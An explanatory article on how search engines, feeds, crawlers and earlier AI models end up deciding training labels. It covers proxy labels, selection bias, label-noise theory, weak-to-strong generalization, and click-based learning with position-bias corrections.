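# When Search Engines, Feeds and Earlier Models Decide the Labels in Training Data

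## What does it mean for a ranking algorithm to label data?

Most machine learning models learn from examples. Most commonly, each example comes with a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give. A photograph filed under "nurse" has the label "nurse". People write some labels by hand, but many datasets contain labels that nobody wrote. Their builders collected the material through a search engine, social media feed, web crawler or older AI model that had already ranked it for another purpose, and they treated a high rank as the label.

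Suppose someone building an image classifier types "nurse" into an image search and saves the first 500 results in a folder called "nurse". The builder chose the search term and the number of pictures, but the search engine's ranking determined which pictures got the label, including some that ranked well but showed something else. Nobody looked at the individual pictures to judge whether they showed a nurse, so in effect the ranking algorithm labeled the data.

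People often label training images by the search that returned them. A tutorial by Ingham and Howard for fastai, a popular programming library, teaches students to build a bear classifier this way. The student searches Google Images, scrolls to load the pictures, runs a short script that saves their addresses, and downloads them into a folder whose name becomes the label. Google Images showed at most 700 results per search. Three folders (grizzly, black and teddy bears) gave 448 pictures for training and 111 for checking, and the classifier soon got about 2.7% of the checking pictures wrong. But those 111 pictures came from the same searches, so the error rate reflects agreement with Google's results as much as the ability to recognize bears. Ingham and Howard tell students to look through the pictures with the largest errors and delete the ones that don't belong, but this can't recover bear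 pictures that Google ranked below the first 700.

The target label is the property the builder wanted to record, here whether the picture shows a nurse. The upstream ranker is the outside system whose ordering decided which items reached the dataset, here the image search. Its ranking objective is the quantity its engineers built it to increase, for example the share of searchers who click on a result. The cut-off is the score or rank below which items are left out of the dataset or count as negative, here rank 500.

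Google's *Datasets*, a lesson for developers, uses the term "proxy label" for a label that is close to the target but not identical to it. For example, a subscription to a bicycle magazine can be a proxy for owning a bicycle, because a subscriber probably owns one. The lesson warns that a model trained on a proxy is only as useful as the connection between the proxy and the thing to predict. In the nurse folder, the proxy is "ranked in the top 500 for the word nurse", and the builder knows very little about how that ranking is connected to the target.

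### The forms the substitution takes

A ranking can stand in for a label by inclusion, by class, or by weight and preference.

With inclusion, the ranking only determines whether an item is kept or dropped. Developers often select training text for language models this way. The model learns to continue the pages it receives, so each page that passes the cut-off becomes an example of how to write, and a page that fails has no effect on training.

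When the label is a class, the ranking sorts items into positive and negative examples, as with the nurse folder. The negatives matter as much as the positives, since a builder may treat everything below the cut-off as "not a nurse". *Proxy Fairness* (2018) borrows an example from the sociologist Robert Merton. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Descartes never held one. A dataset that used Academy members as its positive examples of great thinkers would count him as a negative because there was no 41st seat.

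When a ranking supplies a preference or a weight, the label is only relative. It places item A above item B, or gives A more influence on training. Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues (2017) built labels of this type on purpose in *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*. They used BM25, a classic formula that scores a document by how well its words match a query, to score documents for a large set of queries. In one of their set-ups, each training example held a query, two documents and their BM25 scores, and training penalized the new model when it failed to put the higher-scoring document clearly ahead. In another, the model had to reproduce the scores.

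Research on search engines draws a similar division. *Computational Methods in Professional Communication* (2020) defines bias in ranking as the systematic and unfair "exclusion, inclusion or prominence" of items. Class is missing from that list because a search engine only returns results for a word. The dataset builder turns those results into a class by naming the folder that holds them.

### The kinds of upstream ranker

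Search engines and crawlers are the oldest kind. A crawler, the program that fetches web pages, can't fetch them all, so it must prioritize, and a page it never reaches can't appear in any search result or dataset built from its crawl. Search engines then rank what the crawlers found. Researchers saw early that this ranking could replace hand labeling. In *Learning Object Categories from Google's Image Search* (2005), Fergus, Fei-Fei and colleagues set out to learn an object category "from just its name", using raw image search results. The practice continues. *Webly Supervised Multi-Label Recognition* (2026) describes work that uses search keywords and tags as labels for web images, and notes that a single keyword often misses other objects in the same picture.

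Feeds rank posts, videos or products for a particular user, usually to increase engagement, meaning measured reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A dataset builder who keeps replies with more than 1,000 likes as examples of good writing is using engagement as the label. The order of the feed also affects those reactions. *Proxy Fairness* points out that films placed high in a list of recommendations are watched more, so a model trained on viewings learns partly from the earlier placement, and a small bias in the first ordering can become severe as the cycle of ranking and training repeats.

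Some builders know this and try to correct for it. LinkedIn's engineers, in *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example* (2017), needed training data for a new recruiting search that had no users yet, so they inferred it from the logs of the older keyword search. A candidate got a middle grade if a recruiter clicked on them but didn't write to them. To keep position from distorting the clicks, the engineers shuffled the top 100 results at random for some of the traffic. This removed the old order within the top 100, but the keyword search still determined which candidates were in it.

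Earlier AI models are the third kind. A teacher is a model whose outputs or judgments are used to train another model, called the student. For example, a large chatbot might write 50,000 answers that are used to train a small one. This is called distillation when the aim is to reproduce the teacher's behavior, usually in a smaller and cheaper model. Google Research's *From Vision to Language* describes a two-stage version. In the first stage, a teacher predicts labels for unlabeled data, and a new teacher of equal or larger size trains on those predictions. In the second, distillation produces a smaller student for use in a product.

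A teacher model can also grade answers instead of writing them. A reward model is trained on preference data to score answers, and its scores steer another model's training. If it gives 0.9 to a polite refusal and 0.4 to a blunt one, training pushes the other model toward politeness. Here, a trained model's "learned values" are whatever it consistently favors when choosing among possible outputs, with no implication that it has feelings or beliefs. For example, an image generator has a learned value if it draws a young woman in blue scrubs nearly every time someone asks for "a nurse."

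### Why the substitution goes unnoticed

A dataset builder who uses a search engine can see which results it returns but not why it returns them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that standard image search engines have complex retrieval and filtering pipelines, which often include computer vision systems. So a researcher who trains a vision model on search results may unknowingly be training it partly on another vision model's output.

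In *Webly Supervised Learning of Convolutional Networks*, Chen and Gupta (2015) trained a network on images from Google's image search, and it did about as well as one trained on ImageNet, a large hand-checked image collection. They worried that this accuracy might come from Google's own neural network, which might have helped rank the images. To check, they trained a second network on images downloaded before March 2013, when Google's image search did not yet use that type of network. The second network scored only about 1% lower, although the older images were fewer and noisier. This is decent evidence that Google's network does not explain the accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about other things the network might have learned from the ranking, because both sets of images came from Google's search.

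The owner of a ranker often doesn't know that anyone is using its output as labels. Engineers at Google described the general problem as a form of technical debt, the long-run cost of moving quickly in software. A 2014 workshop paper by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues listed "undeclared consumers" and hidden feedback loops among the risks, and *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gave a fuller account. An undeclared consumer is a system that uses another model's predictions as input without telling that model's owner, perhaps by reading a log file that anyone in the company can open. A change to the first model can then damage the second system in ways that neither team expects. The Google engineers thought this use was hard to detect without access controls, because developers close to a deadline use the most convenient signal.

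In what they call a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. If the first system improves, people click differently on the reviews, and the second system's behavior changes as it learns from those clicks. In a direct loop, by contrast, a model influences the selection of its own future training data.

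Sculley and colleagues were writing mainly about predictions that become inputs to another model. Predictions that become labels are arguably worse. A model trained against sound labels can learn to discount a misleading input, but nothing else in the training data corrects a misleading label, so the model scores best by reproducing the mistake.

The consumers are even harder to find outside a single company. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, a firm that collects search results and resells them. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), accused SerpApi of sending disguised bots under constantly changing names. Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026) that a US judge dismissed the suit in July 2026, holding that plain results such as URLs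 and snippets are public facts outside copyright. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Google lost again in November and got 21 days to amend its complaint. The case is about scraping in general, not labels, but a search company that catches a reseller's bots still can't see what the reseller's customers do with the results.

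The ranker also keeps changing. Google's *How we update Search to improve your results* says there may be dozens of updates in a given week, too many for the company to describe each one, and Google tells site owners that it does not announce its smaller core updates. Two builders who run the same query six months apart may therefore get different datasets under the same label. Sculley and colleagues warned that even a real improvement to a signal can do harm, because a model that has adapted to a miscalibrated signal will make errors once someone fixes it without notice. They proposed freezing a versioned copy of the signal. A builder who saves 500 pictures has frozen the results but has no copy of the ranker that produced them.

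### Random errors, an unequal world and the ranker's share

A ranker's errors differ from random label noise, which averages out over many examples. If an annotator mislabels one picture in ten at random, the mistakes affect every sort of nurse equally, and the right pattern still emerges with enough pictures. A ranker's errors lean in one direction, so saving ten times as many results doesn't average them out.

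Chen and Gupta found that Google's top results for common objects were "pretty clean", but that this cleanliness was itself a source of bias, because the engine favored pictures of a single centered object against a plain background. They cite an earlier finding that more than 40% of the cars Google returned were shown from a 45-degree angle. Every one of those pictures may be correctly labeled "car", so checking only for wrong labels would not reveal the bias.

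Ranking can also produce wrong labels that follow a pattern. For *Webly Supervised Learning for Skin Lesion Classification* (2018), researchers submitted skin images with expert diagnoses to Google's search by image and gave the top results the same diagnosis as the query. The search ranks by general visual similarity, and the researchers warn that this does not guarantee the same medical class. Mistakes are likely to be most common among lesions that look alike but have different diagnoses, which are the cases where dermatologists most need help. The researchers still used the images, but corrected for noise during training.

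Bias added by a ranker is different from bias already present in the world. Suppose women are 85 of every 100 nurses in a country, 88 of every 100 nurses in photographs on the web, and 96 of every 100 in the first 500 search results. A dataset with 85 women per 100 would accurately record an unequal occupation. The next three points come from who takes and posts photographs. Only the last eight come from the ranker, and they would distort the available photographs even for someone content to have a model reflect the world as it is. The final figure of 96 can't be divided this way without the other two, so the effect of selection has to be examined separately.

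### Deliberate use

Using a ranker can still make sense, because hand labeling is slow and expensive and the substitutes have done well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) found that noisy web images were surprisingly good for teaching a model to distinguish closely related categories, and extended recognition to more than ten thousand of them. Chen and Gupta's best network, trained first on Google results and then on Flickr photographs, scored 44.7 out of 100 on a standard object-detection test before any tuning on that test's data, the same as the network trained on ImageNet. A network trained on the Flickr photographs alone scored 38.1, so the search engine's cleaner results were a real help.

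A model trained on a ranking algorithm's scores can rank better than the algorithm. The models that Dehghani and colleagues trained on BM25's scores beat BM25 by over 13% on a news collection and 35% on a web collection, measured by mean average precision, a standard score for ranking quality. The researchers credited the volume of training data, letting the models learn their own representation of the text, and a training goal that rewarded the right order without requiring the models to reproduce BM25's exact scores and their flaws.

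Their work differs from the nurse folder in that everyone knows what the labeler was. BM25 is a published formula, so a reader who suspects that it overrates documents with many matching words can check whether the new model does the same. The builder of the nurse folder recorded a word and perhaps a date, but not the objective the ranking algorithm used to select the pictures, so nobody can later compare that objective with the target label.

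Radford and colleagues partly avoided this when they assembled 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions. They also used about 500,000 search queries, but only to find pairs whose text contained the query's words, and they trained the model on the full text instead of the query. The query list included the names of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, so popularity with searchers still influenced which pairs were included. The paper at least documents that rule, so later users of the model can find it.

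## What does a model learn when a ranking score replaces the label?

A model trained on ranked data learns which items the upstream ranker tends to keep. Whether it also learns the target label depends on the inclusion probability, which is the chance that an item with given features passes the ranker and enters the dataset. Write this as π(x), where x stands for everything the model can see about an item, such as the words on a page. (The π is only a name here, not the number 3.14.)

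### Classifiers

Suppose a builder labels pages above the cut-off 1 and pages below it 0, then trains a classifier to output a probability. Among pages with the same features x, a share π(x) is labeled 1. The standard loss for such a classifier is lowest, on average, when the output equals π(x). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output therefore approaches the probability that a page with features x passes the cut-off.

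The target label matters only through the ranker's treatment of it. Let q(x) be the probability that a page with features x is good, e(x) the chance that the ranker keeps such a page if it is good, and b(x) the chance that the ranker keeps it if it is bad. Then:

π(x) = e(x)·q(x) + b(x)·(1 − q(x))

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the simpler case where b(x) is zero, so every kept page is good and the rejects include both good and bad pages. If e(x) is the same for all good pages, say 0.3, the classifier's output is 0.3·q(x). That is too low everywhere, but it puts the pages in the right order, and dividing by 0.3 recovers q(x).

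If e(x) varies with the features, a page that is less likely to be good can get a higher score. A page with a 90% chance of being good and an e(x) of 0.3 scores 0.27, while a page with a 50% chance and an e(x) of 0.8 scores 0.40. The data determine only the product of the two numbers, and other pairs of values would explain the same data equally well. To separate them, the builder needs outside knowledge of how the ranker selects pages.

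Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, say that most data of this kind have a selection bias, for example toward positives that are easier to obtain or more obvious. The bias is fairly harmless if a good page's chance of selection falls only as the page becomes more borderline, because the scores still come out in the right order. A ranker that misses borderline good pages therefore does less damage than one that misses clearly good pages from a particular region.

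### Generative models

A generative model, such as a language model, sees only the kept items. Let p(x) be the share of the crawl made up of item x. Among N crawled items, N·p(x) are copies of x, and N·p(x)·π(x) of these pass the ranker. If Z is the overall share that passes, the dataset holds N·Z items, and x makes up this share of them:

p(x)·π(x) / Z

Language models normally train by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to make the training data as probable as possible. The model does this best by reproducing the distribution of the kept items, so it learns p(x)π(x)/Z. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of update for models that retrain on selected outputs. They assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact optimum, so real models only approximate the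 formula.

Only differences in π between items affect what the model learns. If the ranker had kept half as many items of every kind, Z would have halved too, and the model would have learned the same thing. But suppose two phrasings of a sentence are equally common on the web, and the ranker keeps 40% of the pages with the first and 20% of the pages with the second. The model should then write the first phrasing twice as often as the second. It would do the same if the ranker had kept everything and people used the first phrasing twice as often, so the kept pages alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

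*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies selection by users of image generators, who typically see four pictures and pick one to enlarge. Picking one of K candidates can raise any picture's share by a factor of at most K, so picking one of four can raise it at most fourfold. As K grows, the result approaches the formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model's scores to train a chatbot. The image generator shifts toward what users prefer in much the same way, although its training includes no scores or rejected pictures.

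### A check that finds nothing wrong

Suppose a crawl holds 500 pages from each of two groups, A and B, which could be two regions or two dialects. Each group has 200 good pages. The ranker treats the pages as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 500 | 500 |
| Good pages in the crawl | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
| Good pages kept | 160 | 80 |
| Bad pages kept | 20 | 10 |
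| Share of kept pages that are good | 89% | 89% |
| Share of rejected pages that are good | 12.5% | 29% |
| Positive rate the model learns | 36% | 18% |

A builder who reads a sample of the kept pages finds that eight in nine are good in each group. But the classifier learns that 36% of A's pages and 18% of B's are positive, when the true figure is 40% for both. A generative model trained on the 270 kept pages gets twice as many pages from A as from B.

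Decisions about single pages can be worse than you would expect from these averages. Suppose the features fully determine a page's group and whether it is good. The classifier then outputs 0.80 for good pages from A and 0.40 for good pages from B, and 0.07 for bad pages from A and 0.03 for bad pages from B. A builder who accepts only pages that score above 0.5 will accept all of A's good pages and none of B's.

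The evidence of the problem is in the rejected pages, where good pages are more than twice as common in group B. Hand-labeling a sample of the rejected pages would allow a correction.

### Random and systematic errors

Random label errors are milder, and the proof is short. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents it for a noise model that Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988. Suppose a process flips each label with the same probability η, whatever the item, and a classifier has a true error rate of R. The classifier disagrees with a label either because the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − η)R, or because the label is wrong and the classifier is right, which has probability η(1 − R). Adding these gives:

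measured error = η + (1 − 2η)·R

With 20% of labels flipped, a classifier with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 23%, and one with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 26%. The better classifier still has the lower measured error at any flip rate below one half, but more data is needed. The sample size in Diochnos's guarantee grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. This is a factor of 2.8 at a 20% flip rate and 25 at 40%.

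Flip rates that vary between items don't always change the best decision either. Diochnos also describes Massart noise, in which the flip rate depends on the item but always stays below one half, so the correct label is still the more common one for every item. The ranker breaks this condition by marking 60% of group B's good pages as negative, which is why the classifier rejected them all.

The labels in group B still carry information. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives a looser condition for this, which is that the two flip rates at each x (good items marked bad and bad items marked good) add up to less than one. In group B they add up to about 0.63. Good pages from B therefore still score above bad pages from B, and a lower threshold for that group would recover them, but a builder would have to know about the bias to set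 one.

In practice, harder, ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to get wrong labels, according to *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026). With a fixed ranker, chance may play no part. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that when a rule or a weaker model supplies the labels, a given input is either always labeled correctly or always labeled incorrectly. If the features that led to the wrong labels are available to the model trained on them, more data teaches it to reproduce the errors more exactly.

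A labeling model's systematic errors can harm the models trained on its labels more than random errors at the same rate. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, to label 50,000 images of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not. It got 27.2% of them wrong. They trained student models on these labels plus 10 to 1,000 expert labels, and trained others on correct labels after flipping 27.2% of them at random. They compared the students by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive above a random negative, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels reached 0.84 to 0.85, and those trained on the randomly flipped labels reached 0.94 to 0.96. On photographs of skin lesions, systematic errors led to an AUC 0.08 to 0.20 lower than random errors did.

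On chest X-rays the result reversed, and models trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher than models trained on randomly flipped ones. Each X-ray could show several conditions, most of them rare. If 20 patients in 1,000 have a condition, flipping 28% of the labels at random leaves about 14 true cases among about 270 false ones. BiomedCLIP's labels reflected only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but this was a useful clue to most of the conditions. In theory, a model can learn the right ranking from randomly flipped labels if it has enough data, but 5,000 noisy labels were evidently too few. So systematic errors aren't worse than random ones in every dataset, and the task matters as well as the error rate.

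Khan and Misri (2026) found a similar gap in text in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Their model sorts messages, such as support tickets, into categories. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they changed 20% of the training labels to a random wrong option, and by 7.4 points when they changed 20% to the option most easily confused with the right one. These results come from single training runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Random errors in 10% of the labels had no detectable effect, but random errors can still do harm. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that large neural networks can memorize even random wrong labels and then do worse on new data.

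### When the ranking objective carries over

The ranking objective transfers strongly when the student's inputs include features that predict the score. If the 1,000 pages contained no information about their group, the classifier would learn a positive rate of 27% for both groups, which is too low but equal. Real pages usually do contain such information in their topic, dialect or layout.

A stricter cut-off makes the dataset more lopsided, even if the ranker is no more biased. Suppose scores in groups A and B follow bell curves of the same width, and A's average is half a standard deviation higher. If the cut-off lies midway between the averages, the ranker keeps 60% of A and 40% of B, so an item from A is 1.5 times as likely to get in. If the cut-off is two standard deviations higher, the ranker keeps 4.0% of A and 1.2% of B, and an item from A is 3.3 times as likely to get in.

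Transfer is also strong when the student has no independent labels. Xu and colleagues measured how many independent labels it takes to change this. With only 10 expert labels, adding BiomedCLIP's 50,000 labels raised the AUC on the tissue images from 0.58 to 0.85. BiomedCLIP's labels stopped helping at about 100 expert labels. Students trained on 5,000 expert labels alone scored 0.97, but adding BiomedCLIP's 50,000 lowered the score to 0.87. Good labels may therefore fail to correct for a biased labeler if the biased labels outnumber them ten to one.

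A bigger student model didn't help much. Xu and colleagues tried six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters, and when BiomedCLIP's labels dominated, all six scored between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports a similar result in deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Standard systems had been stuck at 79–83% accuracy for a decade, and retraining three of them with corrected labels, and no other change, raised their scores by several points.

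Replacing the label with a ranking score barely matters when the score and the target agree, or when the ranker misses good items at the same rate everywhere. Later training can also override the effect of the replacement. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) analyzes models that retrain repeatedly on a mixture of real data and earlier models' output. The model converges to a biased distribution if the real data stay biased, but recovers if their bias fades over time, though the speed at which the bias fades limits how fast the model recovers. This mathematical result holds under stated assumptions, which a builder who keeps using the same ranker for new data would not meet.

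### Students that beat their labelers

The best argument against all this is that models often do better than whatever labeled their training data, as the models trained on BM25's scores did. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) reports many more cases. In one, an old image model with 56.6% accuracy labeled pictures to train a newer model. The newer model reached 64.2%, about 40% of the way from the old model's accuracy to the 74.9% it reached when trained on correct labels.

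This happens because the student already has some knowledge of its own. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ask how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%, and attribute the gain to what each has learned that the other hasn't. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in simple models that a student can learn easy features from the teacher and rely on its own earlier training for hard ones. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find theoretical settings where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so that cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold, and other settings where the student doesn't improve on the teacher.

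For a student model to outperform its labeler, the labeler's errors must be hard to predict from the input. Burns and colleagues tested this with science questions. When the labeler used only a subset of the student's features, so that the student could copy it exactly, the student improved very little on it. When they replaced the labeler's errors with the same number of random errors, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In a further test on a range of language tasks, they made copying trivial by adding the labeler's prediction to the text of each question. This reduced the share of the gap that students closed from about 20% to 0.2%.

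What counts as hard to predict depends on the student. Lang and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can match the rule perfectly by looking for those two words and learn nothing more. A student built on a language model's representation of the whole text did better than the rule, because reviews with wrong labels resemble many reviews with right ones, and the student couldn't fit the mistakes without getting the similar reviews wrong. This protection weakens when the labeler shares the student's weaknesses. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of self-improving vision-language models, notes that errors concentrated where the student already fails reinforce those failures.

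Group imbalance can also remove the student's advantage. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, prove in a simplified setting that a student with enough teacher-labeled data beats its teacher if a minority group has the same share in both models' training data. If the shares differ, say 40% for the teacher and 10% for the student, the student can do worse than the teacher even with unlimited data. Their experiments on four image datasets fit the theory. An upstream ranker that favors one group could create this kind of mismatch, although they didn't test that.

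Upstream rankers probably produce both kinds of error. A search engine uses signals that are missing from the student's input, such as click histories. When these signals are unrelated to the content, the errors they cause are effectively random for the student. Other preferences, such as Google's preference for plain backgrounds in image results, are visible in the items themselves, and any image model can learn them.

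A generative model has less chance than a classifier to correct errors in its training data. A classifier can recover from a wrong label if similar items are labeled correctly, but pages that the ranker dropped are missing from the generative model's data. A larger generative model trained on the same pages would mostly fit p(x)π(x)/Z more closely, including the ranker's effect, π(x).

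## Can click data be separated from the ranking that produced it?

People can only click on what a ranking showed them. They also click more on whatever it placed near the top, which researchers call position bias. Clicks are still an attractive way to fill in missing labels, because a person makes each one and search engines and online shops record them in huge numbers at almost no cost.

The usual starting point is the examination model, in which a person clicks on a result only if they look at it and it is relevant. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, write it as:

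P(click) = P(looked at) × P(relevant)

As with the chance of selection times quality in the previous section, clicks reveal the product but not the two numbers behind it.

### What people look at and what they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked Cornell University students to answer ten questions using Google while a camera tracked their eyes. In the first round, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first.

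Google might have put the better result first. So in a second round, a program between the students and Google changed the order of the results. Some students got Google's order, some got the top two results swapped, and some got the whole list reversed. None of them suspected anything. Judges separately ranked the results by how promising they looked.

| Order and judges' preference | Result pages | Clicked only the first result | Clicked only the second result |
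|---|---|---|---|
| Google's order, first result better | 36 | 19 | 1 |
| Google's order, second result better | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped, first result better | 28 | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped, second result better | 36 | 10 | 7 |

When the judges preferred the second result, clicks moved only partway toward it, so relevance was not the only influence. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because the students seemed to trust Google's ordering. The simple examination model can't explain it, since the students looked at both results about equally often. The counts are small, and the second round had only 22 students.

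The students didn't rely on the order alone, though. When the list was reversed, the average rank of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. So clicks reflect both the results and the ranking.

Clicks can help compare results within a list. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, the third is probably better. In the first round, this rule agreed with the judges on 80.8% of pairs, while two judges agreed with each other on 89.5%. Another rule treats a clicked result as better than the unclicked one just below it. Joachims and colleagues calculated that this rule would be right 62.4% of the time even if everyone blindly clicked on the first result, because Google's order was already better than chance. Labels can therefore look fairly accurate even when they only repeat the ranker's order.

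### Inverse propensity weighting

A builder who knows how often people look at each position can correct for the differences by giving more weight to clicks in positions people look at less often. In inverse propensity weighting, each click counts as one divided by the result's propensity, which is the chance that someone looks at it.

Suppose 1,000 people run the same search. Everyone looks at page A, at rank 1, and 40% of them find it relevant, so it gets 400 clicks. Only half look at page B, at rank 5, but 60% of those find it relevant, so it gets 300. A has more raw clicks. Weighting divides each click by the share of people who looked at the page, so each click on B counts as 1/0.5 = 2. That gives B 600 and leaves A at 400, which matches the true rates of 60% and 40%.

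The same calculation works for any page. If N people see a list containing a page with propensity p and relevance r, the page gets N·p·r clicks on average. Dividing by p leaves N·r, which doesn't depend on the page's position.

The estimate becomes unreliable when p is small. If only 1% of people looked at page B, it would get about six clicks, each counting as 100, and one extra click would move its estimated relevance from 60% to 70%. The propensities also have to be right. A builder who thought 25% of people looked at rank 5, when 50% did, would credit B with 1,200 relevant views from 1,000 people.

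The method fails for a page that the ranker never showed, because p is zero. The page gets no clicks whether its relevance is 0% or 90%, so no weighting can estimate its relevance. Weighting can correct the order within a list, but it can't recover pages that fell below the cut-off. LinkedIn's engineers faced the same limit when they shuffled their top 100 candidates.

### Two explanations for the same clicks

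Platforms often don't know the propensities, so many try to learn them from the clicks. A popular tool is the two-tower model, which has one neural network for relevance and another for position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, cite its use at Airbnb, Yandex and YouTube. The model adds the two networks' outputs and turns the sum into a click probability:

P(click) = σ(θ_k + γ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

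Here θ_k is the effect of position k, and γ is the document's relevance to the query. The function σ converts any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 50% and σ(−1) is about 27%. After training, the platform drops the position network and ranks documents by γ alone.

Now suppose a search engine always shows document 1 at rank 1 and document 2 at rank 2, with click rates of 50% and 27%. Two very different explanations fit these rates exactly:

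| | Equal relevance, costly position | No position effect, worse document |
|---|---|---|
| Position effects (θ₁, θ₂) | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Relevance (γ₁, γ₂) | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Click rates in the usual order | 50% at rank 1, 27% at rank 2 | 50% at rank 1, 27% at rank 2 |
| Click rates after a swap | 50% at rank 1, 27% at rank 2 | 27% at rank 1, 50% at rank 2 |

Any other values of θ₂ and γ₂ that add up to −1 also fit. A billion more clicks in the same order would make the estimates of 50% and 27% more precise but wouldn't help choose between the explanations. Relevance is not identifiable, meaning that the data don't determine it uniquely. Showing the documents in the opposite order for a while would reveal which explanation is right.

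Hager and colleagues prove that relevance can be recovered in two situations, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. In the first, some documents, though not necessarily all, appear at more than one position for the same query. If one document appears at ranks 1 and 2, and another at ranks 2 and 3, the model can compare all three positions.

In the second situation, pages stay in place but their features overlap across positions. Suppose the model calculates relevance from a page's features, and two nearly identical pages appear at ranks 1 and 2 for different queries. If similar features always give similar relevance scores, position must explain most of the difference in clicks. This estimate of position's effect is only approximate, and it improves as the pages become more alike. Close matches become rarer as the number of features grows, which makes the effect harder to estimate.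 Deep networks can also give very different scores to similar pages, which weakens the comparison.

Hager and colleagues tested this by simulating a million search sessions with queries and pages from Bing. When the model's form matched the simulated users' behavior, it recovered the position effects from features alone, even though the ranking never changed. A model with a separate relevance value for each document recovered them only when the ranking included some random shuffling.

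### Better rankers, worse students

The logging policy is the ranking a platform uses while it records clicks. Zhang and colleagues found that two-tower models ranked worse when trained on clicks from a better logging policy, and Hager and colleagues later saw the same pattern in their own simulation. This would be a problem for any company that keeps improving its search engine and retraining on the resulting clicks.

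These experiments used rankings with a fixed order, so a lack of swaps is part of the explanation. But Hager and colleagues doubted it was the whole explanation, because swaps either connect the positions or don't, while the students' performance declined gradually.

They then proved that if relevance is identifiable and the model can represent users' true behavior, the logging policy has no effect on what the model learns. Problems arise when the model is misspecified, meaning it can't represent that behavior, and its errors are related to where the ranker placed pages. Suppose the ranker moves fresh news pages to the top, but the model has no information about freshness. Pages at rank 1 then get more clicks than the model's features predict. The model attributes the extra clicks to position, corrects for too much position bias, and underrates the fresh pages.

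The simulations had a similar flaw. Researchers had imitated a very good search engine by sorting documents according to human experts' relevance grades. The student's features couldn't fully predict those grades, so the simulated ranker relied on information that wasn't available to the student. The decline therefore doesn't show that a good ranker must produce bad training data.

It does show how a hidden ranking signal can distort a student, and real search engines use many such signals. Hager and colleagues tried giving more weight to documents in positions where the ranker rarely put them. This reduced the ranker's influence when the ranking included some randomness, but not when the ranking was fixed.

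Corrections for position alone have done little on real logs. Yu and colleagues trained rankers on about 260,000 queries from Sogou, a Chinese search engine, and scored the rankers by nDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ordered, where 1 is perfect. Training on raw clicks gave 0.8673, and a standard correction for position bias gave 0.8660. The best method, which also tried to separate position from relevance, reached only 0.8684.

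### What outsiders can recover

All of these corrections need information that only the platform has. The platform records how often each item appeared at each position and how often people clicked it, and it can shuffle results to find out more. Someone who downloads the top 500 results has none of this. Repeating the search over several weeks may reveal pages that changed places, but not how often people clicked them at each position. Even a competitor that obtains some clicks, as Bing did with clicks made on Google, can't control the order of the results.

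Public datasets of user behavior have the same problem. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) gives the example of MovieLens, a research site that recommends films and has released widely used datasets. Its users had already seen its recommendations, so a test on these data favors new systems that resemble the MovieLens recommender. Chaney and colleagues ask platforms to at least record which recommender was running when they collect such data.

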